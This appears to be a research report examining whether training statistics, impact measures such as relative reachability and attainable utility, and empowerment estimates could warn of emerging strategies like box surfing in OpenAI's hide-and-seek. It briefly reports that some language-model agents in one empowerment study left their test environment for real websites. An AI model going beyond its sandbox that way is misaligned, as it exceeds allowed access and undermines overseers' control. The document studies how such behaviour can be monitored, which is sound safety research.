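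The result depended heavily on how a situation was defined. A lone agent moved boxes farthest when the bonus was based only on the boxes' positions on the floor. When the bonus also included their rotation and velocity, or everything that one to three agents could observe, the boxes moved much less. A second method, random network distillation, rewards agents for observations where one network is still bad at predicting the output of another, fixed network. With the full set of observations, it did slightly better than counting.

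OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion", without the shelters seen in hide-and-seek. The agent that moved boxes farthest earned its reward for putting them in new places, so it is no surprise that they travelled a long way. A high value for box movement is therefore not evidence of a strategy. (The published plot has no curve for hide-and-seek agents, so it can't show whether they moved boxes more or less than the explorers did.)

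Reading movement alongside reward helps with this problem. If hiders move boxes farther during preparation and also stay hidden longer, the movement is probably useful to them. If ramps move more in the main phase while hider reward falls, seekers are probably bringing them to forts, even though the movement statistic doesn't record direction. This works less well for surf defence, where hiders locked more boxes and their reward still fell. Someone who expected a successful defence to raise hider reward would have wrongly concluded that the extra locking wasn't helping.

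## Do the counts mean the same thing in other versions of the game?

The counts often don't mean the same thing in other versions, because fairly small changes to hide-and-seek alter which counts go with which strategy. The same strategy can push a count to its maximum in one version and leave it at zero in another, and two strategies with opposite purposes can produce nearly the same counts. An alarm threshold chosen from one run may therefore not work in a run of a different version.

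Baker and colleagues trained agents in several variants of the game but published object statistics only for the one with food rewards. Readers have to infer the counts for the others from the descriptions of play.

### Ramp defence without locked ramps

The quadrant game is a much simpler version, which Baker and colleagues used mainly for illustration. It has one room in the lower right corner, with one or two doors whose positions vary. Two cubic boxes start inside the room, and a single ramp starts inside or outside it. Hiders can start anywhere, but seekers always start outside the room. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp.

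The first four strategy phases all appear. Hiders push the boxes into the doors and lock them, and seekers respond by dragging the ramp to the wall of the room and jumping in. Since the hiders can't lock the ramp, they pull it into the room before they seal the doors. In the published example, one hider fetches the ramp while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate.

In the quadrant game, the number of locked ramps would stay at zero throughout training. In the main game, it should approach 2 as hiders learn ramp defence. An alarm based on that increase would never go off in the quadrant game, even though the hiders had solved the same problem.

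Ramp movement during preparation is a better guide, since it should rise with ramp defence in both versions. It would probably rise less in the quadrant game, because the hiders can leave the ramp alone whenever it starts indoors. If it starts indoors in half the episodes, and they drag it 4 m in the rest, the average is 2 m. Hiders in the main game would average roughly 4 m, so a 3 m threshold that detects ramp defence there would miss it in the quadrant game.

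A statistic that included direction would do worse. In the quadrant game, ramp defence leaves the ramp in the same room as the hiders, so the ramp would often end up closer to them, as it does when a seeker brings a ramp to a fort.

The lock count for boxes has a different problem because it has almost no room to rise. There are only two boxes, and building a fort already requires locking one or both, depending on the number of doors. If half the layouts have one door, hiders who lock only the boxes they need average 1.5, and the count would rise to 2 if they later locked the spare box too. A late rise in locked boxes accompanied surf defence in the main game, but here it would mean very little, because the seekers have nothing to surf on once the ramp and both boxes are indoors.

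### Boxes as shields

Baker and colleagues also made the layouts less varied to see how much the strategies depended on random variation. They kept the batch size constant and recorded how many phases the agents reached.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting places | Walls | Phases reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
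| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

In the two settings marked "shields", the hiders' second strategy was to run away carrying boxes as movable cover. This may be because a lone hider without walls has to close every side of a fort in 96 timesteps. Larger teams reached ramp defence without walls.

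Hiders can't carry locked boxes, so carrying boxes as shields should raise box movement but not the lock count. Much of the extra movement would come in the main phase, when there is a seeker to hide from. In the main game, a rise in main-phase box movement was the only reported sign of box surfing in the counts. Hiders carrying shields could cross a threshold based on that rise before the seekers have learned to use a ramp, let alone surf. Checking the lock count as well would help, since surfing appeared long after the hiders had begun to lock boxes.

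Even the settings that reached all six phases need different thresholds. If every number of boxes from 3 to 9 is equally common, an average of 6 locked boxes means that hiders leave none loose. With exactly seven boxes, the same average could mean that they leave one loose every time, and one is enough for a seeker to surf on. Using the share of boxes locked instead of the number would fix this, but it wouldn't correct for team size. Single hiders lock fewer boxes than larger teams do, so a threshold taken from mixed teams would be too high for them.

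### Forts that keep seekers in

Building serves a different purpose in the food protection game. A walled arena contains only 50 food pellets, seven elongated boxes, three hiders and two seekers. Each time a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker gets 3 points and every hider loses 3. Only the hiders can move for the first 100 of the 200 timesteps, and only the seekers can move for the last 60. After the preparation phase, hiders also lose a point whenever they are too close to the walls.

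The hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during preparation and wall them in with boxes. While two hiders push, the third follows at a distance, then fetches a box and closes the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two elongated boxes to make the trap secure. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, and write that the behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

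The counts would look much like those for an ordinary fort. Box movement during preparation would rise. The number of locked boxes would probably rise too, although Baker and colleagues don't mention locks in their description of this game. The hiders can't hold the trap shut by hand in the last 60 timesteps, and the seekers could drag a loose box aside. An observer who expected the large fort might see two locked boxes out of seven and conclude that the hiders were still learning to build it.

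Reward would show that something was wrong with that reading, because the seekers would be collecting very little food even though the fort looked unfinished. The simplest statistic for resolving this would be the distance the seekers move during preparation. They can't move by themselves then, so any distance above zero means that another agent has pushed them. This would be easy to log, but there was no obvious reason to do so before this experiment.

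### Stalled or slow?

If a count doesn't change, the run may have stopped making progress or may need more time. Several of Baker and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to tell which.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" reports that halving the default batch size, from 64,000 snippets of play to 32,000, had only a marginal effect on the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence. Runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it, possibly because smaller batches contain too few examples of a rare success. A batch of 64,000 ten-step snippets holds about as much play as 2,700 episodes, and a batch of 8,000 about as much as 330. If a useful new behaviour occurs in one episode in a thousand, the larger batch contains two or three examples on average, while the smaller one usually contains none.

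Training also depends on the critic's input, which by default covers the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent itself could see, training reached ramp use but not ramp defence with the same computing budget.

The way the algorithm assigns credit suggests why. It measures how far the critic's estimate turns out to be wrong from one timestep to the next, and counts such an error against an action taken k timesteps earlier with a weight of

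(0.998 × 0.95)^k

After 96 timesteps, the length of the preparation phase, the weight is only about 0.006, so a hider that locks a ramp at the start of a game gets almost no credit directly from the points it later earns. The credit has to come from a critic that raises its estimate soon after the lock. A critic can do this if its input covers the whole arena, but a restricted critic has at most a record of what its own agent has seen, which may not show that a second ramp is still loose behind a wall.

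The run with the restricted critic would probably show ramp movement rising in the main phase and staying high, while the number of ramps locked during preparation stayed low. The default run should have looked the same during ramp use, for about 10 million episodes, before the hiders learned to lock the ramps, so an observer could not tell from these two counts which run she was watching. She might suspect a stall if the ramp-use phase lasted much longer than 10 million episodes, but that figure comes from one setup. Baker and colleagues report that giving each agent its own locks instead of team locks, or changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, could drastically increase the experience needed.

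The phase totals in the randomisation experiment have the same weakness, because Baker and colleagues don't give training lengths for them. If training in the main game had stopped after 350 million episodes, its total would have been four phases. The agents without walls that reached four phases may have been unable to go further, or they may have needed another 200 million episodes.

The variants with food show how much the timing can depend on small details. In one variant, a pellet disappears when a hider comes close, and a new one appears elsewhere in a central square. The hiders need a fort around the whole square to benefit fully. The table shows how much experience preceded the final behaviour in this variant and in food protection.

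| Game | Change in the rules | Final behaviour | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving food | Square's side is 1/6 of the arena's | Fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| Moving food | Square's side is 1/5 of the arena's | Fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| Moving food | Square's side is 1/4 of the arena's | Small fort; hiders ignore the food | – |
| Food protection | No penalty near the walls | Seekers trapped, one hider inside with them | 35 billion |
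| Food protection | Penalty after preparation | Seekers trapped | 70 billion |
| Food protection | Penalty throughout | Seekers trapped, after hiders push them with a box | 140 billion |

Making the square 20 percent wider tripled the experience the hiders needed to build a large fort, and widening it a further 25 percent led them to build only a small one. At 40 billion samples, the box counts in these two versions could have looked much alike, because the hiders were building small forts in both. The hiders in the smaller of the two squares built the large fort about 5 billion samples later, while those in the wider one never did. The penalty in food protection had a similarly large effect on timing but hardly changed the final behaviour.

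### Independent rebuilds

Researchers have rebuilt parts of the game several times, usually to test faster ways of training. The table shows how far the agents got in each rebuild. Two of the rebuilds used object statistics, in both cases for ramps.

| Rebuild | Version of the game | Furthest phase described | Measure of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kanitscheider and Edwards | One room, two boxes, one ramp | Ramp defence | Reward and ramp displacement |
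| Mei and colleagues | Published settings, then a larger playground | Ramp defence | Reward; ramps locked in the larger playground |
| *AgentGarten* | Its own simulation | Ramp use | Examples of play |
| Variational curriculum (VACL) | One seeker, one hider that doesn't move, one ramp | Ramp use, as a separate task | Success rate |
| Subgame curriculum (SACL) | One room, one box, one ramp | Ramp defence | Hider reward |

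Kanitscheider was also an author of the original paper, so his rebuild is not fully independent.

*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes VACL, a method that starts with easy versions of a task and gradually adds harder ones near those the agent can already solve. After 25 million timesteps of VACL training on a desktop machine, the seeker got into the hider's room in 99.7 percent of attempts. With randomly chosen starting positions and the same amount of training, it succeeded in 15.3 percent. OpenAI's agents needed about 100 million episodes, or 24 billion timesteps, to reach ramp use, but they also had to learn everything that came before it, against hiders that were learning too.

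*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* repeats this ramp task with the same easy starts, with the ramp next to the wall and the seeker next to the ramp. A seeker that starts there can learn to use the ramp while hardly moving it. It would have to drag the ramp farther only as the starts got harder. Ramp movement would therefore rise after ramp use had begun, whereas in OpenAI's game the two rose together.

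That paper is mainly about SACL, which applies a similar idea to both teams. SACL starts 70 percent of training episodes from positions the agents have reached before, chosen because the agents still seem to have something to learn there. In a room with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one lockable ramp, SACL went through the first four phases with half the samples ordinary self-play needed.

This way of training would distort the counts. An episode might begin with the box already locked in the doorway and add 1 to the lock count and nothing to box movement, whatever the hiders do next. The mix of starting positions also changes as the agents learn, which would change the averages. To get meaningful counts, a researcher would have to use only the 30 percent of episodes that begin normally, or run separate test games.

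In this version, hiders also defend against the ramp in two ways, either bringing it into the room or pushing it far from the wall and locking it. The lock count would be 0 if they brought the ramp indoors without locking it, and 1 if they locked it outside. Switching from locking the ramp outside to bringing it indoors unlocked could therefore lower the count without making the hiders less safe.

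The researchers dated the phases by the turning points of hider reward instead. The reward fell to about −20, rose to 30, dipped to 25 as seekers learned to use the ramp, and then reached 40. The dip is small, because if preparation takes up 40 percent of the 80-timestep episode, as in OpenAI's game, ramp use reduced the share of the main phase that hiders spent hidden from about 81 to 76 percent. Ramp movement might well have shown the shift more clearly.

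SACL's rule for choosing starting positions might itself carry over between versions better than the counts. It gives each position s a weight of

w(s) = α · (average change in the critics' estimates for s since the last update)² + (variance between the critics' current estimates for s)

where α sets the balance between the two terms, and the critics are one for each team, with the sign of one reversed so that they should agree. The weight doesn't depend on which objects agents can lock or where a safe place for the ramp would be. When the estimates rise and fall from phase to phase, a large weight marks positions where agents still have much to learn within the current phase. During fort building, SACL favoured positions with the hiders inside the room, and during ramp use it favoured those with the seeker close to its walls. The average weight might therefore jump when a new strategy starts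 to work, though the researchers didn't use it to date the phases.

None of these rebuilds has been shown to reach box surfing, although others may have. In SACL's version it was hardly possible, because the hiders use the only box to block the door. The published evidence linking the counts to the last two strategies therefore comes from OpenAI's three training runs, and no independent run has tested a threshold for either strategy.

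Simulation speed is no longer the main obstacle to such a test. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) present Madrona, an engine that runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor, in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*. Their port of hide-and-seek runs at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single processor. At that speed, the roughly 110 billion timesteps that OpenAI's agents played before surf defence would take about 16 hours, plus the time needed to train the network. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) describes a newer engine that exceeds 33 million steps per second with one agent, but its developers built it for multi-agent search and report training cooperative policies in it, not a sequence of competing strategies. The original code is less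 convenient to start from because OpenAI has archived it, and its issues page still lists errors with missing modules and with the environment files.

But a faster simulator doesn't guarantee the same strategies. Surfing worked because OpenAI's game let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and because a grabbed box moved with them. If a port changed either rule, seekers might be unable to surf, and the box-movement curve would then show no surfing no matter how long they trained.

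## Could an impact measure have given warning?

An impact measure could have responded to box surfing more clearly than the box movement statistic did, but probably not before seekers had started to surf. This conclusion rests on how impact measures work, since nobody appears to have tried one on hide-and-seek. Such measures are worth considering because they depend less than the counts do on guessing in advance which object or trick will matter.

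AI safety researchers developed impact measures to prevent side effects, not to monitor training. If a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room, the robot may walk through a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't mention vases. Listing everything that the robot should leave alone would take forever. The designer can instead subtract a general penalty for changing the surroundings:

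total reward = task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

A state is the complete arrangement of the environment at one moment, d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β is the penalty's weight.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define deviation by what the agent can still get to. They start with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

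R(x; y) = maximum over all policies of the expected value of γ^N

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.99^10, or about 0.90. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the best possible chance of ever reaching y from x.

Relative reachability is the average loss over all states s in the set S:

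d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) · sum over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A simpler measure would only record whether the agent can still return to the baseline, so breaking one vase would score as badly as breaking a hundred. In a small gridworld (a simulated world made of squares), agents with the simpler penalty pushed a box into a corner, where they could never retrieve it. Agents penalized using relative reachability took a slightly longer route that kept the box movable.

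### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other tasks that someone might want the agent to do. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward that the agent could collect on task i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that task. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

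penalty(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|

and the agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / (Q_1(s, ∅) + … + Q_n(s, ∅))

where R is the original reward and λ sets the weight. The auxiliary tasks can be random. In the gridworld tests, five random reward functions were enough to discourage side effects.

This penalty counts gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its own off-switch keeps more options, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The difference matters for hide-and-seek because a seeker that learns to surf gains options. Krakovna and colleagues point out that either measure can use either rule, so a researcher who wanted to detect surfing could count gains in both measures.

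### Three baselines

| Baseline | State that serves as the comparison | Problem as a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The state at the beginning of the episode | The agent interferes with changes that others cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing all episode | The agent undoes its own work after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing in the last step only | Misses delayed effects, unless a model simulates what happens next |

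Krakovna and colleagues tested for the first two problems. Agents using the starting-state baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. Some agents using the inaction baseline rescued a vase from a belt, collected their reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke.

Both behaviours arise because the agent loses reward when the measure is high. A monitor that only records the measure doesn't create that incentive, so the starting state is a more reasonable baseline for monitoring than for training. However, a measure with this baseline still combines the effects of every agent in the arena.

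### The counts as impact measures

Box movement is close to a crude impact measure with the starting state as its baseline, at least if it means net displacement from the start of the episode. It ignores how many boxes moved, a weakness similar to that of the simpler reachability measure.

Lock counts are closer to a measure of lost options. When hiders lock a box, the seekers lose moves but the hiders lose hardly any, since they can unlock it. A researcher would therefore have to compute reachability separately for each team.

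Suppose that three boxes can each stand in any of 10 places, and that seekers can produce all 1,000 arrangements when every box is loose. With that unlocked arena as the baseline and γ = 1, the seekers' losses are:

| Boxes locked by hiders | Arrangements seekers can still produce | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 |

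The third lock adds only 0.009 to this version of relative reachability, although it leaves the seekers no box to ride. Fort building would already have pushed the measure close to its maximum, so surf defence could raise it only slightly when it appeared hundreds of millions of episodes later. The plain lock count is the better signal here because it rises by 1 with each lock.

A high value doesn't mean that anything bad has happened, either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized in proportion to the mass of the plant's waste. The penalty is the same for oxygen as for poison, so the controller may choose a reaction that releases less waste, even if most of it is toxic. In hide-and-seek, an alarm triggered by lost options would go off when hiders built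 their first forts, which is a harmless and ordinary use of the boxes.

### A seeker outside a fort

Surfing looks more promising, because it changes where a seeker can go much more than it changes where the boxes are. An invented arena has 25 places on the floor, 21 outside a closed fort and 4 inside. The main phase has just begun, and a seeker stands outside with one loose box and a ramp that the hiders have locked at the edge. The fort has no ramp inside, so a seeker that jumps in can't get out. During preparation, the hiders dragged one of the fort's boxes 5 m.

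Before it learns to surf, the seeker pushes the loose box 1 m and stops. After it learns, it drags the box to the ramp, rides the box back to the fort and jumps in, leaving it 2 m from where it started. To keep the arithmetic simple, the state is only the seeker's position, γ is 1, and the hiders don't move. Each auxiliary task is to reach one of the 25 places, with a reward of 1 for success.

| Measure | Before it can surf | After |
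| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum box movement, whole episode | 5 m | 5 m |
| Net movement of the loose box | 1 m | 2 m |
| Places reachable from outside, best possible policy | 25 | 25 |
| Places reachable from outside, seeker's learned policy | 21 | 25 |
| Relative reachability at the end, with the start of the main phase as baseline | 0 | 0.84 |
| Largest scaled attainable-utility penalty for one action | 0 | 0.84 |

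The maximum box movement doesn't change. The number of places the seeker has learned to reach grows by 4, or 19 percent. Relative reachability in its published form wouldn't detect this growth, because it counts only losses. It also takes the maximum over all possible policies, including those no seeker has learned. The physics allowed surfing from the first episode, so the best possible policy could always reach all 25 places.

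The 0.84 comes from the jump, because a seeker that drops into the fort loses access to 21 of the 25 places. Both measures score this much like pushing a box into a corner, as a large change that the agent can't undo. A seeker that jumped in from a ramp would get the same score, so the measures couldn't distinguish surfing from ramp use. But after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, jumps into closed forts should have been rare, and a rise in such scores would have been easier to notice than a slight rise in box movement.

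Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis on recorded games. Even if it's right, the score rises only in games where a seeker gets over the wall, so it would change at the same time as surfing, not before it.

### Could reachability have risen first?

Measuring what the best possible policy could do would have given a kind of warning. Throughout the 270 million episodes between ramp defence and surfing, that policy could still have got into many of the forts. A program that computed exact reachability would have shown this while the researchers believed that the sequence was over.

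To compute exact reachability, the program has to find the best policy, which means it has to discover surfing. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure isn't tractable beyond gridworlds, partly because it needs the reachability between every pair of states. If we divide the 18-metre square into 1-metre cells, one seeker and one box have about 105,000 joint positions, which makes 11 billion pairs. A second box raises the number of pairs to about 10^15, without counting heights, angles or locks.

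In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from the agent's experience. They first treated all states as unreachable from one another. Each time the agent moved from one state to the next, they recorded that step and connected it to the routes already known.

Joining records from different games could in principle give advance warning. Suppose that a seeker in one game accidentally steps from a ramp onto a box. In another game, a seeker standing on a box happens to push itself along. In a third, a seeker drops into a fort from a box that stood against the wall. No seeker has surfed all the way, and the first two accidents may have earned no reward, in which case training would do little to reinforce them. But the joined record contains a complete route into a fort, so estimated reachability could rise before any seeker had carried out the whole strategy. The eight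 counts would be very unlikely to rise that early.

This only works if the same states recur. Hide-and-seek generates a new layout for every episode, and positions vary continuously, so two games almost never contain exactly the same state. A researcher would have to treat similar states as identical, and might then join steps that don't connect, for example by treating a box touching the fort and a box just short of it as the same state. The estimate also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, which isn't true when hiders are reacting.

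Attainable utilities would probably change later, because the agent has to learn the Q-values as it trains. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent explored at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes. That is enough in a small grid, but random play in hide-and-seek would almost never produce a complete surf. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, getting into a closed fort would therefore look unattainable until seekers had surfed into some.

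Larger environments also limit the choice of auxiliary tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die by simple rules. Learning the values of random reward functions would have taken far too much experience, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. It came from a neural network that had learned during random exploration to compress each observation into one number. In hide-and-seek, a number learned that way would probably carry little information about surfing.

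### What counts as doing nothing?

Both inaction baselines are hard to define in a game with opponents. If the hiders had done nothing all episode, the seekers would have found them quickly without needing a ramp. In the real game, the hiders build a fort and a seeker drags a ramp to it. This differs from the baseline partly because of the seeker's own choices, but the measure would count the ramp's movement as the hiders' impact. Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in chaotic environments, where small differences grow until nearly every action appears to have a large impact.

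The stepwise baseline avoids much of this by changing only one action at a time, and Turner and colleagues intended it to account for other agents' responses. But in hide-and-seek, even one idle step can matter, because a hider next to a locked box has to keep choosing to lock it. If doing nothing means switching every action off, a hider that just keeps its fort locked could get a high impact score at every timestep. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash.

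A researcher could define doing nothing as leaving all locks as they are. This seems sensible, but it is a decision specific to this game, and impact measures were attractive because they would need fewer such decisions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the baseline as what happens by default and says that the right choice of baseline may not be obvious in many settings.

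### Has anyone used one as a detector?

No published study up to 2026 seems to have used relative reachability or attainable utility to detect a new strategy during training. Lindner and colleagues come closest to proposing this, suggesting that a high impact value could prompt the designer to give feedback instead of directly reducing the agent's reward. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) grades agents on their side effects as well as their reward, but doesn't identify when their behaviour changed. More recent work still uses these measures to restrain agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

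The closest experiment uses empowerment, which measures how strongly an agent's actions influence the states that follow. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates it from records of what agents did, so the estimate depends on the policy an agent follows. In one gridworld test, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very low empowerment, an agent with an open route had more, and an agent shut in by boxes it could move had the most.

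Song and colleagues also gave language-model agents a shopping website where they had to find a password and log in. Entering valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits of estimated empowerment, and entering invalid ones scored −0.094 (the estimate can fall slightly below zero). The difference was clear for passwords, but not for usernames alone. Like a jump into a fort, a login is a single action that opens up places the agent couldn't reach before. The researchers suggest using empowerment to monitor for such moments without listing them in advance.

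Song and colleagues also found cases where empowerment was a poor measure of skill. One model scored unexpectedly high because 40 percent of its runs had left the test environment for real websites, which a monitor should flag. In a customer-service test, however, smaller models scored high because they invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages, so a monitor would have raised a false alarm. The study compared finished models, so it didn't test whether empowerment rises before, during or after a strategy shift during training.

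Two other studies monitored the interaction between agent and environment with measures that aren't impact measures. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports that its measures detected 89.3 percent of deliberately introduced disturbances, compared with 44.0 percent for reward. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because an alarm on any of its four measures counted as a detection, while reward was a single measure. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) tested a similar approach on trained agents that had stopped learning. Its detection rates leave out runs that were unstable before the disturbance, because setting the threshold requires a steady baseline, which hide-and-seek agents don't provide while they are still learning.

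*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) followed agents through training, using logical rules that describe their behaviour. The rate at which these rules applied stabilised before the reward curve did. But this shows when existing behaviour settled, which is different from when a new strategy appears.

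## Have behaviour statistics given early warning in other training runs?

In a few other training runs, a statistic changed well before the behaviour it related to. But the researchers discovered this afterwards, and they either knew beforehand what might go wrong or had worked out how the finished system operated. Most of the published statistics changed at the same time as the behaviour, as the hide-and-seek counts seem to have done.

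### Aggression among apple collectors

Baker and colleagues cite two DeepMind studies from 2017 as precedents for tracking agents with statistics designed for one environment. In one of them, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. An agent scores a point for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Removing the other agent earns no points directly, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired.

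The researchers measured aggression by the beam-use rate, the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were in the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the opponent for longer. These differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When learning changed the rate, it almost always raised it.

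An early reading of the beam-use rate would therefore have been a fair guide to how aggressive the agents would end up. But the rate couldn't warn of aggression before it appeared, because aggression was defined by that rate. In Leibo and colleagues' formal scheme, a policy counts as defecting if a measure like this one is above a chosen threshold, and as cooperating if it is below another.

The raw firing rate would also have been hard to interpret during training. The agents initially chose all their actions at random, and training gradually reduced that share to 10 percent. With eight actions available, random play fires the beam about 12.5 percent of the time, so a monitor would have recorded a lot of firing at the start and a decline afterwards, even if the agents had learned nothing about the beam.

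In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. The statistic was the average number of wolves per capture. Two kinds of cooperation emerged. In one, the wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Both produce two wolves per capture, so the statistic wouldn't change if a pair switched from one to the other.

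### The collapse of a shared resource

The other precedent is a better candidate for early warning. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents also collect apples, but the apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If the agents strip an area, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. Agents can again fire a beam, which removes any agent it hits for 25 timesteps.

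Individual scores don't show how such a group is doing, so the researchers defined four social-outcome metrics. Let N be the number of agents, T the length of an episode, R_i the total reward of agent i, and t_i the average timestep at which it collects an apple. For one episode, the metrics are:

- efficiency: U = (R_1 + … + R_N) / T
- equality: E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2N · (R_1 + … + R_N))
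- sustainability: S = (t_1 + … + t_N) / N
- peace: P = (N·T − total timesteps that agents spend removed) / T

Suppose two agents play for 1,000 timesteps. One collects 60 apples, at timestep 300 on average. The other collects 20, at timestep 500 on average, and spends 100 timesteps out of the game. Efficiency is then 0.08 apples per timestep, equality is 1 − 80/320 = 0.75, sustainability is 400, and peace is 1.9, the average number of agents in play. If apples run out halfway through an episode, nobody can collect any after that, so sustainability must be below 500.

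Perolat and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Episodes | Efficiency | Sustainability | Peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naïvety | 0 to about 900 | Close to its highest level | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Falls to less than half its starting level | Plunges | – |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Recovers | Recovers | Falls |

Sustainability was already falling during the first phase, while efficiency was still high. The agents were learning to head for dense patches, so they collected apples earlier in the episode. The apples regrew fast enough to support this for several hundred episodes, but then harvesting outpaced regrowth. At the low point, the trained agents collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

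Sustainability fell before the apples ran out, and the link is clear because faster harvesting eventually exhausted them. But the decline would have been hard to use as a warning, because sustainability also falls when agents simply become more efficient at a task, and a steady decline doesn't show where the tipping point is. An observer would have needed to know the regrowth rule and suspect that the agents might harvest too fast. Perolat's team had that knowledge and suspicion because it had built the game to study the overuse of shared resources. OpenAI's team had no comparable reason to watch for box surfing.

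Perolat and colleagues also used the metrics to decide where each phase began and ended, as OpenAI's team may have done. The match between the metrics and the phases is therefore not evidence about whether the metrics gave early warning.

The peace statistic would have been misleading on its own. It rose before the collapse because the agents found no benefit in the beam and stopped using it. It fell during the recovery, when apples were scarce and agents learned to remove competitors with the beam. That left fewer agents harvesting at once, which gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

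### Behaviours that came and went in Capture the Flag

In both of these games, the researchers chose in advance what the statistics would measure. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues instead used a program to find the behaviours. They trained a population of 30 agents in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played Capture the Flag, a team game in which players carry the opponents' flag back to their own base. Training lasted about 450,000 five-minute games.

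To describe the agents' behaviour, the researchers did the following:

1. They recorded 1,000 games for each agent under study, always against the same scripted opponents.
2. They cut the games into two-second clips and described every moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible.
3. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers.
4. A clustering program sorted the clips into 32 groups.

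Many of the groups were recognizable tactics, and the researchers plotted how often three of them occurred over training. Agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

These curves count the behaviours, so they change when the behaviours do. They also show the risk of treating any one stage as final. An observer who looked at the agents halfway through training might have concluded that following teammates was a lasting part of good play.

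The method has two advantages over the hide-and-seek counts. Nobody had to guess which objects or movements would matter, and the scripted opponents never learned, so a change in the curves had to come from the agents. But the researchers fitted the groups to a finished set of recordings, which an observer wouldn't have had during training.

Two other things that Jaderberg and colleagues tracked might have changed before the behaviour. One was the agents' rewards. These were fixed in hide-and-seek, but here each agent had its own internal rewards for 13 game events, which evolved during training. The penalty for letting opponents capture the flag roughly doubled, and base defence increased "in line with" it. A larger penalty gives agents a reason to defend, so it could well have come first, but the paper doesn't say whether it did.

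Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could read facts about the game from an agent's internal state. It could read some of them after 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training. That was probably before following a teammate became common, but they didn't compare the dates. Having information about a teammate's location also doesn't mean an agent will follow that teammate, as the later decline in following shows.

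### Abrupt changes between model sizes

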